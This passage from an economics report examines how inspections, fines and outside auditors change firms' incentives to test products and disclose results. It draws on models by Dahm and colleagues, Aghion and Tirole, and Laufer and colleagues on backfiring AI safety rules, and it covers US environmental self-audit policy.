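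Once enforcement is strong enough to secure honesty, a higher fine changes nothing, because nobody pays it. More detection has two opposing effects. An untested firm earns more if it passes, but it passes less often. It passes with probability q/b, which turns the formula for an honest firm into

**K = q × [profit(1) − profit(b)/b]**

More detection raises b, so the value of a test falls only if profit(b)/b, the profit per unit of belief, rises with b. Dahm and colleagues call this condition "strictly increasing average quality". Every convex profit curve that starts at zero meets this condition, as do some curves with concave stretches. By the same formula, an honest firm turns down even a free test if profit(b)/b is higher than profit(1).

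Dahm and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between the quality of information (how honestly firms report) and its quantity (how willing they are to look for it). In one of their examples, the inspector finds only 2.5% of faults, but the fine is 16 times the profit from a product known to be good. Without enforcement, the firm tests any product whose prior probability of being safe is between 0.21 and 0.88. With enforcement, that range shrinks to between 0.28 and 0.81, so the firm stops testing some products that people are already fairly sure are safe or unsafe.

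Enforcement can make silence more attractive even where firms don't choose what they know. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, study firms that learn their own value by chance. Firms below a set value must reveal it, and the others may choose whether to. Stronger enforcement forces more of the low-value firms to disclose. The firms that stay silent are then worth more on average and fetch a higher price, so some firms with moderately good news no longer publish it. Fewer firms disclose overall, although the market's pricing errors get smaller on average. The higher value of silence makes these firms publish less of what they already know, whereas in Dahm and colleagues' model it makes firms test less.

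None of this shows how large the effect is in practice. Dahm and colleagues don't estimate its size, and they say their analysis doesn't show that campaigners for strict enforcement of trial reporting are wrong.

### When better detection calls for a larger fine

In the standard economic theory of crime, which dates to Gary Becker's 1968 work, detection and fines are substitutes. If the police catch more offenders, a smaller fine deters just as well. Since inspectors cost money and fines don't, the cheapest policy combines rare inspections with the largest possible fine.

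That reasoning takes the gain from the offence as fixed. In Dahm and colleagues' model, the gain from hiding a bad result is whatever the public will pay for a product that has passed inspection, and a better inspector increases it. If profit responds strongly enough to belief, a better inspector may need a larger fine to keep firms honest. Dahm and colleagues call the two instruments complements in that case. (The word here describes fines and detection, not audits and testing.)

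In their example, profit equals the cube of the belief, and q and x are both 0.2. If the public expects honesty and the inspector finds half of all faults, the belief about a product that passes is 0.33, and the smallest effective fine is 0.037. If the inspector finds 80% of faults, the belief rises to 0.56. The odds of escaping fall to a quarter of what they were, but the profit from escaping grows more than four and a half times, so the fine has to rise to 0.043. If a regulator set the fine at 0.04 and then raised detection from 50% to 80%, firms would start hiding results again. The required fine rises with detection only between detection rates of 50% and about 83%. Outside that range, better detection allows a smaller fine, as in the standard theory.

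Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds something similar for the seller of an asset who must pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of its value. The seller discloses less often when either the chance of being caught or the damages increase. In Dahm and colleagues' model, however, a higher fine always reduces hiding, and only better detection can increase it.

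### Three ways to secure honesty

Dahm and colleagues work through an example with two customers, A and B. Each sale earns the firm 500 and gives the customer a benefit of 500. A harmful product also causes harm of 900 to A or 1,400 to B, so A buys only if she thinks the product is at least 44% likely to be safe, and B only if he thinks it is at least 64% likely. Before any test result, both put that likelihood at 40%. The firm's test works 60% of the time and costs nothing, while inspection costs 450 times the detection probability. Welfare is the firm's profit plus the customers' benefits, minus harm and the cost of inspection.

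| Policy | Detection | Fine | Who buys after silence and a clean inspection | Does the firm test? | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | None | Nobody | Yes | 480 |
| Rare inspection | 0.09 | 5,000 | Nobody | Yes | 439 |
| Frequent inspection | 0.63 | 300 | A and B | No | 451 |
| Moderate inspection | 0.34 | 990 | A | Yes | 505 |

With no enforcement, customers buy only when the firm publishes a good result, which happens 24% of the time. Rare inspection doesn't change what anyone buys, so its only effect on welfare is the cost of the inspector.

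When inspections are frequent, the firm stops testing altogether. If a product passes, customers believe there is a 0.64 probability that it is safe, which is just high enough for both of them to buy it. The firm then makes every possible sale without testing, and a test could only lose it sales. The inspector is the public's only source of information and misses 37% of harmful products.

Moderate inspection works best. Customer A trusts a product that has passed inspection, while B still waits for a good test result, so the firm has a reason to test. The policy also keeps B, whom the product could harm most, from buying based on an inspection alone.

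The table's rounded inputs give totals of about 450 for frequent inspection and 503 for moderate inspection, which don't exactly match the paper's. The moderate-inspection total does match if the detection rate is 0.336, the lowest rate at which a fine of 990 keeps a firm that sells to one customer honest. The fine of 300 also looks too small. If both customers buy from a silent firm, the fine must be about 590 to meet the honesty condition, though the firm wouldn't test under either fine.

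The pattern in the example is less tidy than the trade-off suggests, because customers with fixed thresholds don't give the firm a profit curve of the required shape. If the fine is always large enough to secure honesty, the formula for K implies that the firm tests when the probability of detection is below 1/6, refuses between 1/6 and 1/3, tests again between 1/3 and 0.63, and refuses above that. Inspection and the firm's own testing are complements between 1/3 and 0.63, where more inspection raises the value of a test from zero to almost 90. At 0.63, B's trust crosses the threshold and the value drops to about minus 220.

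The best policy is at the edge of one of these ranges, where a conclusive result is worth less than 1 to a firm that earns 500 per sale. The policy works because testing is free. If the test's cost, K, were 10, the firm would stop testing, and welfare under the same policy would fall to about 289. The regulator could restart testing by raising detection to 0.37, which would bring welfare to 484, compared with 474 under no enforcement, but to do this it would need to know the firm's testing cost.

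The ranking also depends on inspection being expensive. If inspection cost less than about 263 times the detection probability, rather than 450 times, frequent inspection would be better than moderate inspection, even though it ends the firm's own testing. A fall in the firm's testing harms society only if inspection is a poor or costly substitute for it.

### One policy for two markets

A regulator usually has to apply the same fine and inspection rate to many products. A policy just strict enough to stop one firm from hiding results may be too lenient for another that earns more from hiding them, and tightening the policy may end testing in the second firm's market. Dahm and colleagues argue that it can then be better to leave some results hidden.

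They add a second firm, which earns 560 per sale, and a single customer who buys only if his belief is at least 0.51. Under the moderate policy, his belief reaches at most 0.50 when the firm stays silent, so he buys only after a good test result. The firm therefore tests, and welfare in its market is 722, which brings the total for the two markets to 1,227. If the regulator raises the fine to 1,000 and detection to 0.36, the belief after a clean inspection rises just above 0.51. The customer now buys unless the inspector finds a fault, so the second firm stops testing and total welfare falls to 933. Almost all of the loss is in the second market, where the customer now buys harmful products that the firm's test would have kept from him. Total welfare would fall even if the extra inspections were free.

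Rare inspections with a very large fine wouldn't help either. With a detection probability of 0.09, a fine of 5,000 keeps the firm honest in the first market, and a sufficiently larger one keeps it honest in both. But the total is then only 1,161, because customer A no longer trusts an inspected product. Even the best policy adds only 25 to the total of 1,202 that would result from no enforcement in either market.

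By the paper's own honesty condition, the second firm should publish its bad results, not hide them as the paper claims. Its customer never buys from a silent firm under the moderate policy, so hiding a bad result brings in no sales and risks a fine of 990. Welfare in the firm's market is 722 whether it hides them or not, so the example still shows how stricter inspection can do harm, but not that the regulator has to tolerate hidden results to avoid that harm.

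An example in the 2017 version supports that point better and uses only one market. Dahm and colleagues set profit equal to the square of the belief that the product is good, so a product known to be good earns 1. The prior belief is 0.75, the test works three-quarters of the time, and K is 0.19. The inspector finds 2.5% of faults. With a fine of 23, the firm would have to publish every bad result. A test would then be worth only 0.184, less than K, so the firm doesn't test and welfare is 0.849. With a fine of 21, it tests and publishes about 96% of its bad results, and welfare is 0.905. With no enforcement, it tests and hides every bad result, and welfare is 0.843.

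At a fine of 21, hiding the other 4% earns the firm the same profit as publishing would. The firm keeps testing because the public is slightly suspicious of silent firms. This suspicion lowers the profit of an untested firm that passes inspection from 0.570 to 0.538, which raises the value of a test to 0.215.

The problem disappears when the test is cheaper. With K at 0.1 in the same example, the firm tests even if it has to publish everything, and the fine of 23 gives the highest welfare of the policies compared, at 0.974. The case for tolerating hidden results therefore applies to tests that firms are already close to abandoning.

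### Changing the assumptions

**The inspector looks only for bad news.** A clean inspection raises confidence because the inspector would have reported a fault but never reports that a product is safe. Dahm and colleagues say this effect weakens if the inspector can also confirm that products are safe, and vanishes if the inspector is equally good at finding faults and confirming safety. They add that firms can still test less, because a firm's silence is less suspicious when firms no longer report selectively.

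They don't calculate how much a two-sided inspector would reduce testing, but the earlier illustration gives an idea. Suppose the inspector confirms a safe product as often as a harmful one, and firms report honestly. The highest K the firm will pay is then 20 if the inspector is right 20% of the time and 12.5 if the inspector is right half the time, compared with 22.2 and 16.7 for an inspector who finds only faults. So testing falls further with a two-sided inspector, even without the confidence effect, because a firm with a safe product may have its safety proved for free.

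Dahm and colleagues find a different result when the inspector searches the firm's records and never examines the product. Once detection is good enough to make the firm report honestly, improving it further doesn't change how much the firm tests. In the illustration, K stays at 25 however good the inspector is. An audit of what the firm knows therefore reduces testing less than an equally strict audit of the product, but the public learns nothing from it about products that firms haven't tested.

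**The firm can't fix the product** in the model, so a bad result is useful only to the public. Suppose the firm can repair a known fault for 20 and show that the repair worked, as in the example near the start. This extension is not in the paper. A firm with a bad result would rather repair the product and earn 80 than hide the result, so the fine becomes irrelevant. The firm will pay up to 65 for a conclusive result when there is no inspector, and up to 56.7 when an inspector finds half of all faults. This is a fall of 13%, compared with 62% when repair is impossible.

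The comparison assumes that a fault can no longer be repaired by the time the inspector finds it. If the firm could still fix it for 20 at that point, it could wait for the inspector to look for the fault, and would pay at most 36.7 for its own test. Inspection discourages testing least when early repairs cost much less than late ones.

Firms may also be able to make a better product in the first place. In the model in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding 1982), average quality is too low because buyers can't reliably tell good products from bad. If the government makes every firm test, firms gain a reason to improve their products. People end up better off if the improvement is worth more than the tests cost.

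In Dahm and colleagues' model, a firm that hasn't tested its product pays nothing when the inspector finds a fault in it. They expect that fining firms for not testing would reduce the loss of testing, but leave the analysis to future research. They also warn that a duty to test is hard to enforce. When American regulators approve a drug, they often require the company to run further trials, and companies don't always comply.

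In the illustration, suppose the inspector finds half of all faults, and a firm that has not tested its product pays a separate fine if the inspector finds a fault in it. Testing protects the firm from this fine even if the test is inconclusive. A fine of about 56 would raise the highest acceptable K from 16.7 to 44.4, its level without enforcement, and the firm would still publish its bad results. With a larger fine, the firm would test more readily than if there were no inspector.

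More testing isn't always better, though. Golding finds that firms that can't improve quality never test too little, and may test too much, even without a duty to test. If there were a fine for not testing, a firm could also avoid both fines by running the cheapest test that qualifies, even one with little chance of finding anything. Dahm and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because it fixes the test's chance of success. To stop firms from doing this, the inspector would have to judge how hard they had looked, which is a different job from finding a fault or a hidden result.

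## When the auditor becomes a second source of information

A firm may test less even if nobody will hold a bad result against it, because it may get the same information free from an auditor. The firm in the repair example near the start earned 90 on average if it tested and 50 if it didn't. If an auditor has a 50% chance of running the same test and passing on the result in time, the firm can expect 70 without testing. Its own test is then worth 20 instead of 40, even though the information is as valuable to the firm as before.

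### Two searchers and one answer

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this effect for a boss and a subordinate. Neither knows at first which of several projects is worth doing, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. The subordinate exerts effort e, which is also his probability of learning every project's payoffs. The boss learns them with probability E. If she does, she chooses her own favourite project. If only he does, she accepts his suggestion.

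Write b for what the subordinate gains from his favourite project. His search affects the outcome only when hers has failed, so he searches until

**(1 − E) × b = marginal cost of effort**

The same condition can describe a firm and an auditor who look for the same fault. In an illustration with numbers that aren't from the paper, b is 1 and effort costs e²/2. The marginal cost is then e, so the firm chooses e = 1 − E. If the two search independently, both miss the fault with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

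| Auditor's chance of finding out (E) | Firm's chance (e = 1 − E) | Chance that both fail | Chance that anyone knows | Chance that anyone knows if the firm had stayed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 84% | 96% |

When the auditor's chance of finding the information rises from 20% to 50%, the chance that the firm or the auditor finds it falls from 84% to 75%. It returns to 84% only when the auditor's chance reaches 80%. A government that paid to raise the auditor's chance from 20% to 80% would therefore move the work from the firm to the auditor without making the information more likely to be found.

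A mediocre auditor can reduce total knowledge only at firms that were already testing thoroughly. With costs of this shape, a slightly better auditor lowers the chance that anyone knows, but only while the firm's own chance of success is above one half. If testing cost the firm twice as much, it would succeed half the time with no auditor, and any amount of auditing would then add to what is known. The firm would still cut its own testing, but by less than the auditor contributed.

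### Free-riding and being overruled

The subordinate has reason to search less because he may get a good project anyway and because the boss may reject what he finds. Aghion and Tirole measure how far their interests agree by β, the share of b that he can expect when she chooses. Under the boss's authority, his effort does not depend on β, because his search changes nothing once she is informed.

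If the subordinate has the final decision, only one of the two reasons still applies, which is that he may be able to use her findings. His condition becomes (1 − βE) × b = marginal cost. When E and β are both 0.5, his effort is 0.75, compared with 0.5 when she decides. In this example, free-riding therefore accounts for half of the fall from 1 to 0.5, and her power to overrule him accounts for the other half. By analogy, an auditor who reports to a firm and leaves the decision to it should displace less testing than an equally skilled auditor who also decides what happens to the product.

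The power to overrule a firm can also make it less helpful. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who knows something that would make the boss's search easier. He tells her only if β is greater than e, which means he expects to gain more from her being informed than from his own chance of getting his way. A subordinate who has the right to decide always gains from telling her, unless telling her is itself burdensome.

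The order of the searches matters too. In a variant of the model where the boss investigates only after the subordinate has proposed something, he can't free-ride, because if he finds nothing, she never starts. When their interests agree fully, his effort in the illustration stays at 1 however good she is. An auditor who starts from the firm's own results, as an outside auditor of company accounts may start from internal auditors' work, is therefore a poor substitute for those results. An auditor who tests the product independently is a better substitute, and gives the firm more reason to stop its own testing.

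So far, E has been fixed, but the boss also chooses how hard to search. Suppose she gains 1 from her favourite project and an average of 0.5 from his, and her search costs 0.75E². Each of them then succeeds with probability 0.5, and she ends up with 0.44 after costs. If her search cost doubles to 1.5E², she succeeds with probability 0.2 and he succeeds with probability 0.8. She then ends up with 0.46 after costs, slightly more than when searching was easier for her.

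This happens because a boss who finds it hard to gather information is in effect promising to leave her subordinate alone. Aghion and Tirole show that she should therefore take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. They note that promising to play golf wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe she'd keep the promise. The result assumes that she has no cheaper way to reward a subordinate for searching for information.

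### Experts who want only to persuade

The subordinate wants to know which project is good, but a firm that can't repair its product may care only about what the public believes. A second source can still make such a firm test less. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies several experts who pay for hard evidence and can then hide it. Each wants to push a decision maker's belief in a particular direction. One example in the paper is the US Food and Drug Administration, which hears from drug companies and independent investigators.

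They find that each expert gathers less information when there are other experts, even ones who want the opposite decision. The following illustration, which isn't from the paper, shows why facing a hostile critic doesn't lead a firm to gather more evidence.

In this example, a product has a 50% chance of being safe, and the firm earns 100 times the probability the public assigns to its being safe. The public thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm has secretly tested the product and knows the truth. The firm hides bad results, so if it is silent and there is no other source, the public's belief that the product is safe falls to 0.33. Proof of safety would then raise the firm's earnings from 33 to 100, a gain of 67. A conclusive test shows the product is safe only half the time, so the test is worth 33 on average. The table adds a second source that learns the truth half the time, independently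 of the firm.

| The other source | Average belief in a safe product when the firm is silent | What a conclusive test is worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 33 |
| A critic who publishes only bad results | 0.50 | 25 |
| An ally who publishes only good results | 0.60 | 20 |
| An auditor who publishes every result | 0.67 | 17 |

A firm with a safe product but no proof suffers because the public suspects it of hiding something. Evidence from others tends to correct that mistake. An ally or an auditor may prove the product safe, and even the critic helps through the confidence effect when he finds nothing. The firm therefore loses less by having no proof of its own. If it publishes good evidence, evidence from others doesn't change what it can expect the public to believe, because a rational belief should not rise or fall on average.

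This argument holds only if earnings are linear in belief, as Kartik and colleagues acknowledge. Firms with linear earnings pay for a test only when they can hide a bad result, so the second source displaces only tests whose bad results they could hide.

The decision maker may be better off with a single biased expert than with several, but not always. Suppose a firm's costs rise with the square of its chance of learning the truth, at a rate that leads a lone firm to succeed half the time. Two allied firms would then each succeed about 34% of the time. Together they would prove a safe product safe 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the lone firm, so the public would learn more even though each firm did less.

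A second source of information can also change whether experts disclose evidence they already have. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) finds that a sender has less incentive to hide evidence when someone else can obtain independent information. But *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds that extra senders encourage each one to disclose only if concealment is costly, and discourage disclosure if disclosing is costly. An auditor might therefore lead a firm to run fewer tests but publish more of its results.

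### A duty on one firm in a chain

A firm can also leave the work to another firm that the law makes responsible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts the system for one use. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes.

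The model is about investment in safety. It has no tests or hidden results, and both firms know exactly how safe the product is. It applies to testing only to the extent that a firm's tests make the product safer and can replace another firm's tests.

The developer moves first and raises safety from zero. The specialist may then raise it further but can't lower it. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and the firms split it according to a bargain they strike beforehand. A law can set a minimum safety level for either firm. Each firm either complies or leaves the market, and if one leaves, both earn nothing.

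The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the cost and revenue parameters are all 1 and each firm gets half the revenue.

| Minimum for the specialist | Minimum for the developer | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
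| 0.70 | None | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.338 | 0 |
| 1.00 | None | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a law, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so if the developer did nothing, the product's safety level would reach only 0.25 and revenue would halve. With a legal minimum of 0.49, the developer can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product that meets the minimum. The law therefore makes the product less safe than it was before, even though the firms were already above the minimum.

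Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that whenever costs are quadratic and each firm gets part of the revenue, some minimum placed only on the specialist will backfire. In the table's example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower one changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer.

A moderate duty on one firm can reduce another firm's effort, while a severe duty can increase it. A minimum of 0.70 for the specialist makes the product safer than it would be without a law, but the developer does less than half of what it did before. The developer does more than it would without the duty only when the minimum is above about 0.93. At that level, the specialist would rather leave the market than comply alone, so the developer has to do part of the work to keep the specialist in business.

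The size of the displacement is much less certain than its direction. When Laufer and colleagues let the two firms renegotiate their split after the law sets a minimum safety level of 0.49, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety is still 0.49. The developer's investment drops to zero only if the old split stays in force, as it might well do under a contract signed before the law.

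Duties on both firms can leave both better off, as the last row shows, because each benefits when the other invests more. A private promise to invest more isn't credible, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by cutting back. The law makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that a small enough increase in both firms' investments, starting from what they would invest without a law, always raises both firms' profits and the product's safety. They suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

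They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms could invest in performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. When they varied how investment in one affected the cost of the other, a developer put its own investment into performance if only its specialist faced a safety minimum. It therefore matters which firm bears a duty, a question this report discusses again with the Illinois audit law.

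### When oversight increases effort

In all of these models, someone else's work replaces the firm's. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. There, the overseer checks what people did, so more checking makes them behave better. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model instead looks for the answer that the subordinate was supposed to find.

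An auditor of a firm may do both. To see which effect wins, suppose that when the auditor finds a fault, the firm gains m if it had already found the fault itself, perhaps because it avoids a penalty. This extension of the earlier illustration is not in the paper. The firm's effort becomes

**e = (1 − E) × b + E × m**

Better auditing increases the firm's effort if the firm gains more from having looked when the auditor also finds the fault (m) than when the auditor misses it (b), and reduces effort if m is less than b. In Aghion and Tirole's case, m is zero. If b is 0.5 and m is 0.9, the firm's effort rises from 0.5 with no auditor to 0.7 with one who succeeds half the time.

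But an auditor can reward only the work it can see. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) studies a government agency that writes a regulation and an overseer, such as a court, that can only accept or reject it. Both want a better regulation, but the agency has to do the work. The overseer can see some of that work, such as a detailed written record, but has to guess at the rest, such as informal analysis. It accepts the regulation if it expects an improvement over having no new rule.

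If the agency's preferred amount of visible work is too small to win approval, the agency does more of it. The heavier total workload makes each further hour more burdensome, so the agency cuts back on work the overseer can't see. Suppose quality is twice the sum of the square roots of the two kinds of effort, and the burden on the agency is half the square of total effort. Left alone, the agency puts 0.63 into each kind. If the overseer insists on a quality of 3.36, the agency puts in 1.00 of visible effort and 0.47 of unseen effort. Total effort rises from 1.26 to 1.47, and quality from 3.17 to 3.36.

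In the model, quality always rises when the overseer's demands bind and the agency still goes ahead with the regulation. But the agency could have produced the same quality with less total effort by dividing it evenly, and the waste can be large enough to make the agency abandon the regulation. In the illustration, the agency's net gain from the regulation is 2.29 with an uneven split and 2.36 with an even one. If having no new rule is worth 2.32 to the agency, it will drop a regulation that both sides would have wanted if the overseer could have seen all the work.

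The model concerns agencies, but a firm that needs an auditor's approval to sell its product is in a similar position. It would run more of the documented tests that the auditor can check, and its engineers might spend less time on unscripted testing. A count of test reports would then suggest that auditing and testing are complements, even if the firm had cut its unscripted testing. An auditor who blocked a sale for lack of paperwork could also end a project worth finishing.

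Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that the agency in their model is never worse off, and sometimes better off, if the overseer can see all of its work, because it can then win approval with less effort. They therefore favour expert overseers and easier ways for agencies to show their work over rules that compel disclosure. This conclusion depends on the overseer accepting anything better than the status quo. If the overseer could commit to a tougher standard, it could demand more as it learned more, and the agency might then prefer to hide some of its work.

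Visible and unseen work also do not have to compete. The basic model assumes that doing more of one does not change how useful the other is. But if visible work makes unseen work more useful, and this gain outweighs the growing burden of extra effort, an overseer that demands more visible work gets more of both. This could happen in a firm if a required test showed its engineers where to probe next.

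## Environmental self-audits in the United States

In American environmental law, an "environmental audit" usually means a firm's own check on whether it is obeying the rules. In this section, such audits are therefore a form of the firm's own information gathering, and government inspections are the external audits. Companies and regulators have argued since the 1980s over whether the government should be able to use what a firm learns about itself.

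These checks can be large undertakings. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at four Texas plants. They also describe the case that made the problem well known. The Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, paid for a costly review of its operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about otherwise.

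Other companies had reason to fear the same. An inspector might demand an audit report, an unhappy employee might leak it, or a private plaintiff might obtain it for a lawsuit. In a policy statement on auditing, the EPA (1986) recorded 12 comments about its requests for audit reports, far more than on any other topic.

### The Audit Policy and the state laws

The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually called the Audit Policy, lowers fines for firms that report themselves. An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rules, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. The other, the "gravity" part, is the punishment. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm meets nine conditions:

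- It found the violation through a regular audit or compliance system.
- No law, permit or court order required the check that found it.
- It told the EPA in writing within 10 days, which a revision in 2000 extended to 21.
- It did so before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistle-blower was likely to expose the violation.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
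- It agreed to take steps to prevent a repeat.
- It had not committed a similar violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern over five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent danger and broke no existing order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the EPA.

If a firm meets all the conditions except the one about regular audits, the EPA reduces the gravity part of the penalty by 75%. In both cases, the EPA can still collect what the firm gained from the violation. It also generally won't recommend prosecuting the firm, though it may recommend prosecuting individuals.

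The condition about legally required checks matters for any government considering compulsory audits, because a firm that finds a violation by testing its waste water can qualify for the waiver only if the test was voluntary.

The EPA also promised not to ask for audit reports in routine inspections or use them to open an investigation, a practice it dates to 1986. If it has independent evidence of a violation, though, it can ask for any relevant information. The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) adds that the agency may request a report when it has no other way to tell whether a firm qualifies for leniency. The policy is only guidance for officials, so firms have no enforceable right to the lower fine.

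Many states went further by adopting audit privilege, penalty immunity or both. Under audit privilege, nobody can use a firm's audit report as evidence against it. Under penalty immunity, the state waives or cuts the fine for a violation that the firm finds and reports. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, 26 states had at least one of the two protections and 20 had both, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004).

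The EPA opposed these laws and threatened to take enforcement powers away from states that adopted them. It argued that firms would label almost any evidence an "audit", including health studies and measurements of contaminated sediment, and that courts would have to hold a small trial over each claim.

It also argued that firms didn't need the protection. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find and correct violations before inspectors did. The few large and mid-sized companies that didn't audit mostly saw no need to, and ranked confidentiality among their least important concerns. However, more than half of all respondents said they would audit more in return for lower penalties. Inspections therefore seem to have encouraged firms to start auditing, while fines seem to have discouraged them from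 auditing more. But the companies were describing their own motives, and they had an interest in asking for lower fines.

Friesen (2000), in *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing*, cites a study by the National Conference of State Legislatures that found no significant difference in auditing rates between states with and without audit privilege. She also describes a 1997 model by Mishra, Newman and Stinson in which firms audit more when the regulator has the right to read their reports.

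### Why ordinary fines discourage looking

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) explain how a fine can encourage a firm to fix its problems but discourage it from looking for them. In their model, a firm pays a fine for any harm the regulator discovers, whereas in the inspection model described earlier, it paid only if it knew about the fault.

The firm first decides whether to investigate, and can fix only the problems it finds. If it investigates and leaves a problem unfixed, the regulator is more likely to discover the problem than if the firm had not investigated, because the investigation creates documents and witnesses.

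This illustration takes its detection rates from an example in the paper, but the other numbers are new. A plant causes harm of 100. The repair costs either 40 or 150, with equal odds, and the plant can't tell which without investigating. The regulator discovers the harm 30% of the time if the plant has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. Ideally, the plant would make the repair if it cost 40 but not if it cost 150. An investigation would then save society 60 half the time, so it is worth 30.

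Under strict liability, the plant pays whenever the regulator finds harm. A plant that has investigated will make the right decision about repairs only if its expected fine equals the harm, so the fine has to be 333. A plant that hasn't investigated then expects to pay only 50. If it investigates, it expects to pay 20 for repairs and 50 in fines, a total of 70, so it would choose not to investigate even if investigating were free.

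Half of the gap between the plant's interest and society's comes from problems that aren't worth fixing. For these, investigating only doubles the expected fine from 50 to 100. The other half comes from problems that are worth fixing. Repairing one spares society harm of 100 but spares the plant only the expected fine of 50 it would have faced without investigating. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that public debate had covered the extra risk of being caught but not the weak reward for repairs.

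A negligence rule, which fines firms only for problems they should have fixed, removes the extra risk but leaves the reward weak. Raising the fine doesn't solve the problem either. If the regulator doubles the fine to 667, a plant that hasn't looked for problems expects to pay 100, which is the right amount, but a plant that has looked expects to pay 200. The plant that has looked would then spend 150 on a repair that prevents harm of only 100.

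The solution is to charge a firm less if it has investigated, by just enough to offset the higher chance of detection:

**p₁ × F₁ = p₀ × F₀ = harm**

Here p₁ and F₁ are the detection probability and the fine for a firm that has investigated, and p₀ and F₀ are those for a firm that hasn't. In the illustration, F₁ is 333 and F₀ is 667. The expected fine is 100 either way, so investigating no longer raises it.

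| Rule | Fine if the plant has investigated | Fine if it hasn't | What an investigation is worth to the plant, before its cost | Does the plant make the repair that costs 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 333 | 333 | −20 | No |
| Negligence | 333 if the repair costs 40, otherwise none | Same | 5 | No |
| Strict liability with a doubled fine | 667 | 667 | 5 | Yes |
| Fines that depend on investigation | 333 | 667 | 30 | No |

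Under the last rule, the plant values an investigation exactly as much as society does. The plant gets the lower fine even if it neither reports nor fixes the problem, whereas the Audit Policy requires both. Criminal law differs even more from this rule, since it punishes a firm more severely if the firm knew about a violation and did nothing.

### When the regulator cannot see who has looked

A regulator usually doesn't know how hard a firm has investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three things it could look at instead.

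Firms complain that investigations leave a paper trail, but that trail is also evidence that a firm has investigated. In the paper's example, revealing documents lead to 70% of detections at firms that investigated and 20% at firms that didn't. The regulator can therefore base the fine on how it found the problem, charging a low fine if a document revealed it and a high fine otherwise. The paper sets these fines at one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but its calculation works only if the lower fine is one and a third times the harm. With that correction, the expected fine for both kinds of firm equals the harm they cause.

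A regulator can base the fine on whether the firm reported the problem. If the regulator can verify reports, only a firm that has investigated has anything to report. In the illustration, the regulator could fine the plant 100 for a problem the plant reports and 667 for one the regulator discovers. A plant that has found a problem would rather report it and pay 100 than stay silent and face an expected fine of 200. But firms may report small problems, or invent moderate ones, to draw attention away from large ones.

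The regulator could add a penalty when it finds harm that would have been cheap to repair, since a firm that had looked for the harm would have repaired it. In the illustration, the total fine would be 1,000 for harm that costs 40 to repair and 333 for harm that costs 150. This approach, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call "inverse negligence", punishes firms for their ignorance. It requires the regulator to know what each repair would have cost.

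Under all three schemes, the regulator also needs to know how much an investigation raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking the firms, since they complain about this effect. The model also assumes that the law allows fines as high as needed, which is a strong assumption when a fine may need to be eight times the harm.

### What firms disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites, and the EPA called the policy a success. To see what these disclosures contained, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with roughly 18,400 cases that the EPA had brought in the ordinary way.

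Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those from ordinary enforcement. The largest group, 58% of all disclosed violations, came under one section of a law that requires firms to tell local authorities about hazardous chemicals on their sites. Violations of that section were rare in the ordinary cases. Discharging pollutants into water without permission, the most common violation in the EPA's administrative cases, was almost absent from the disclosures.

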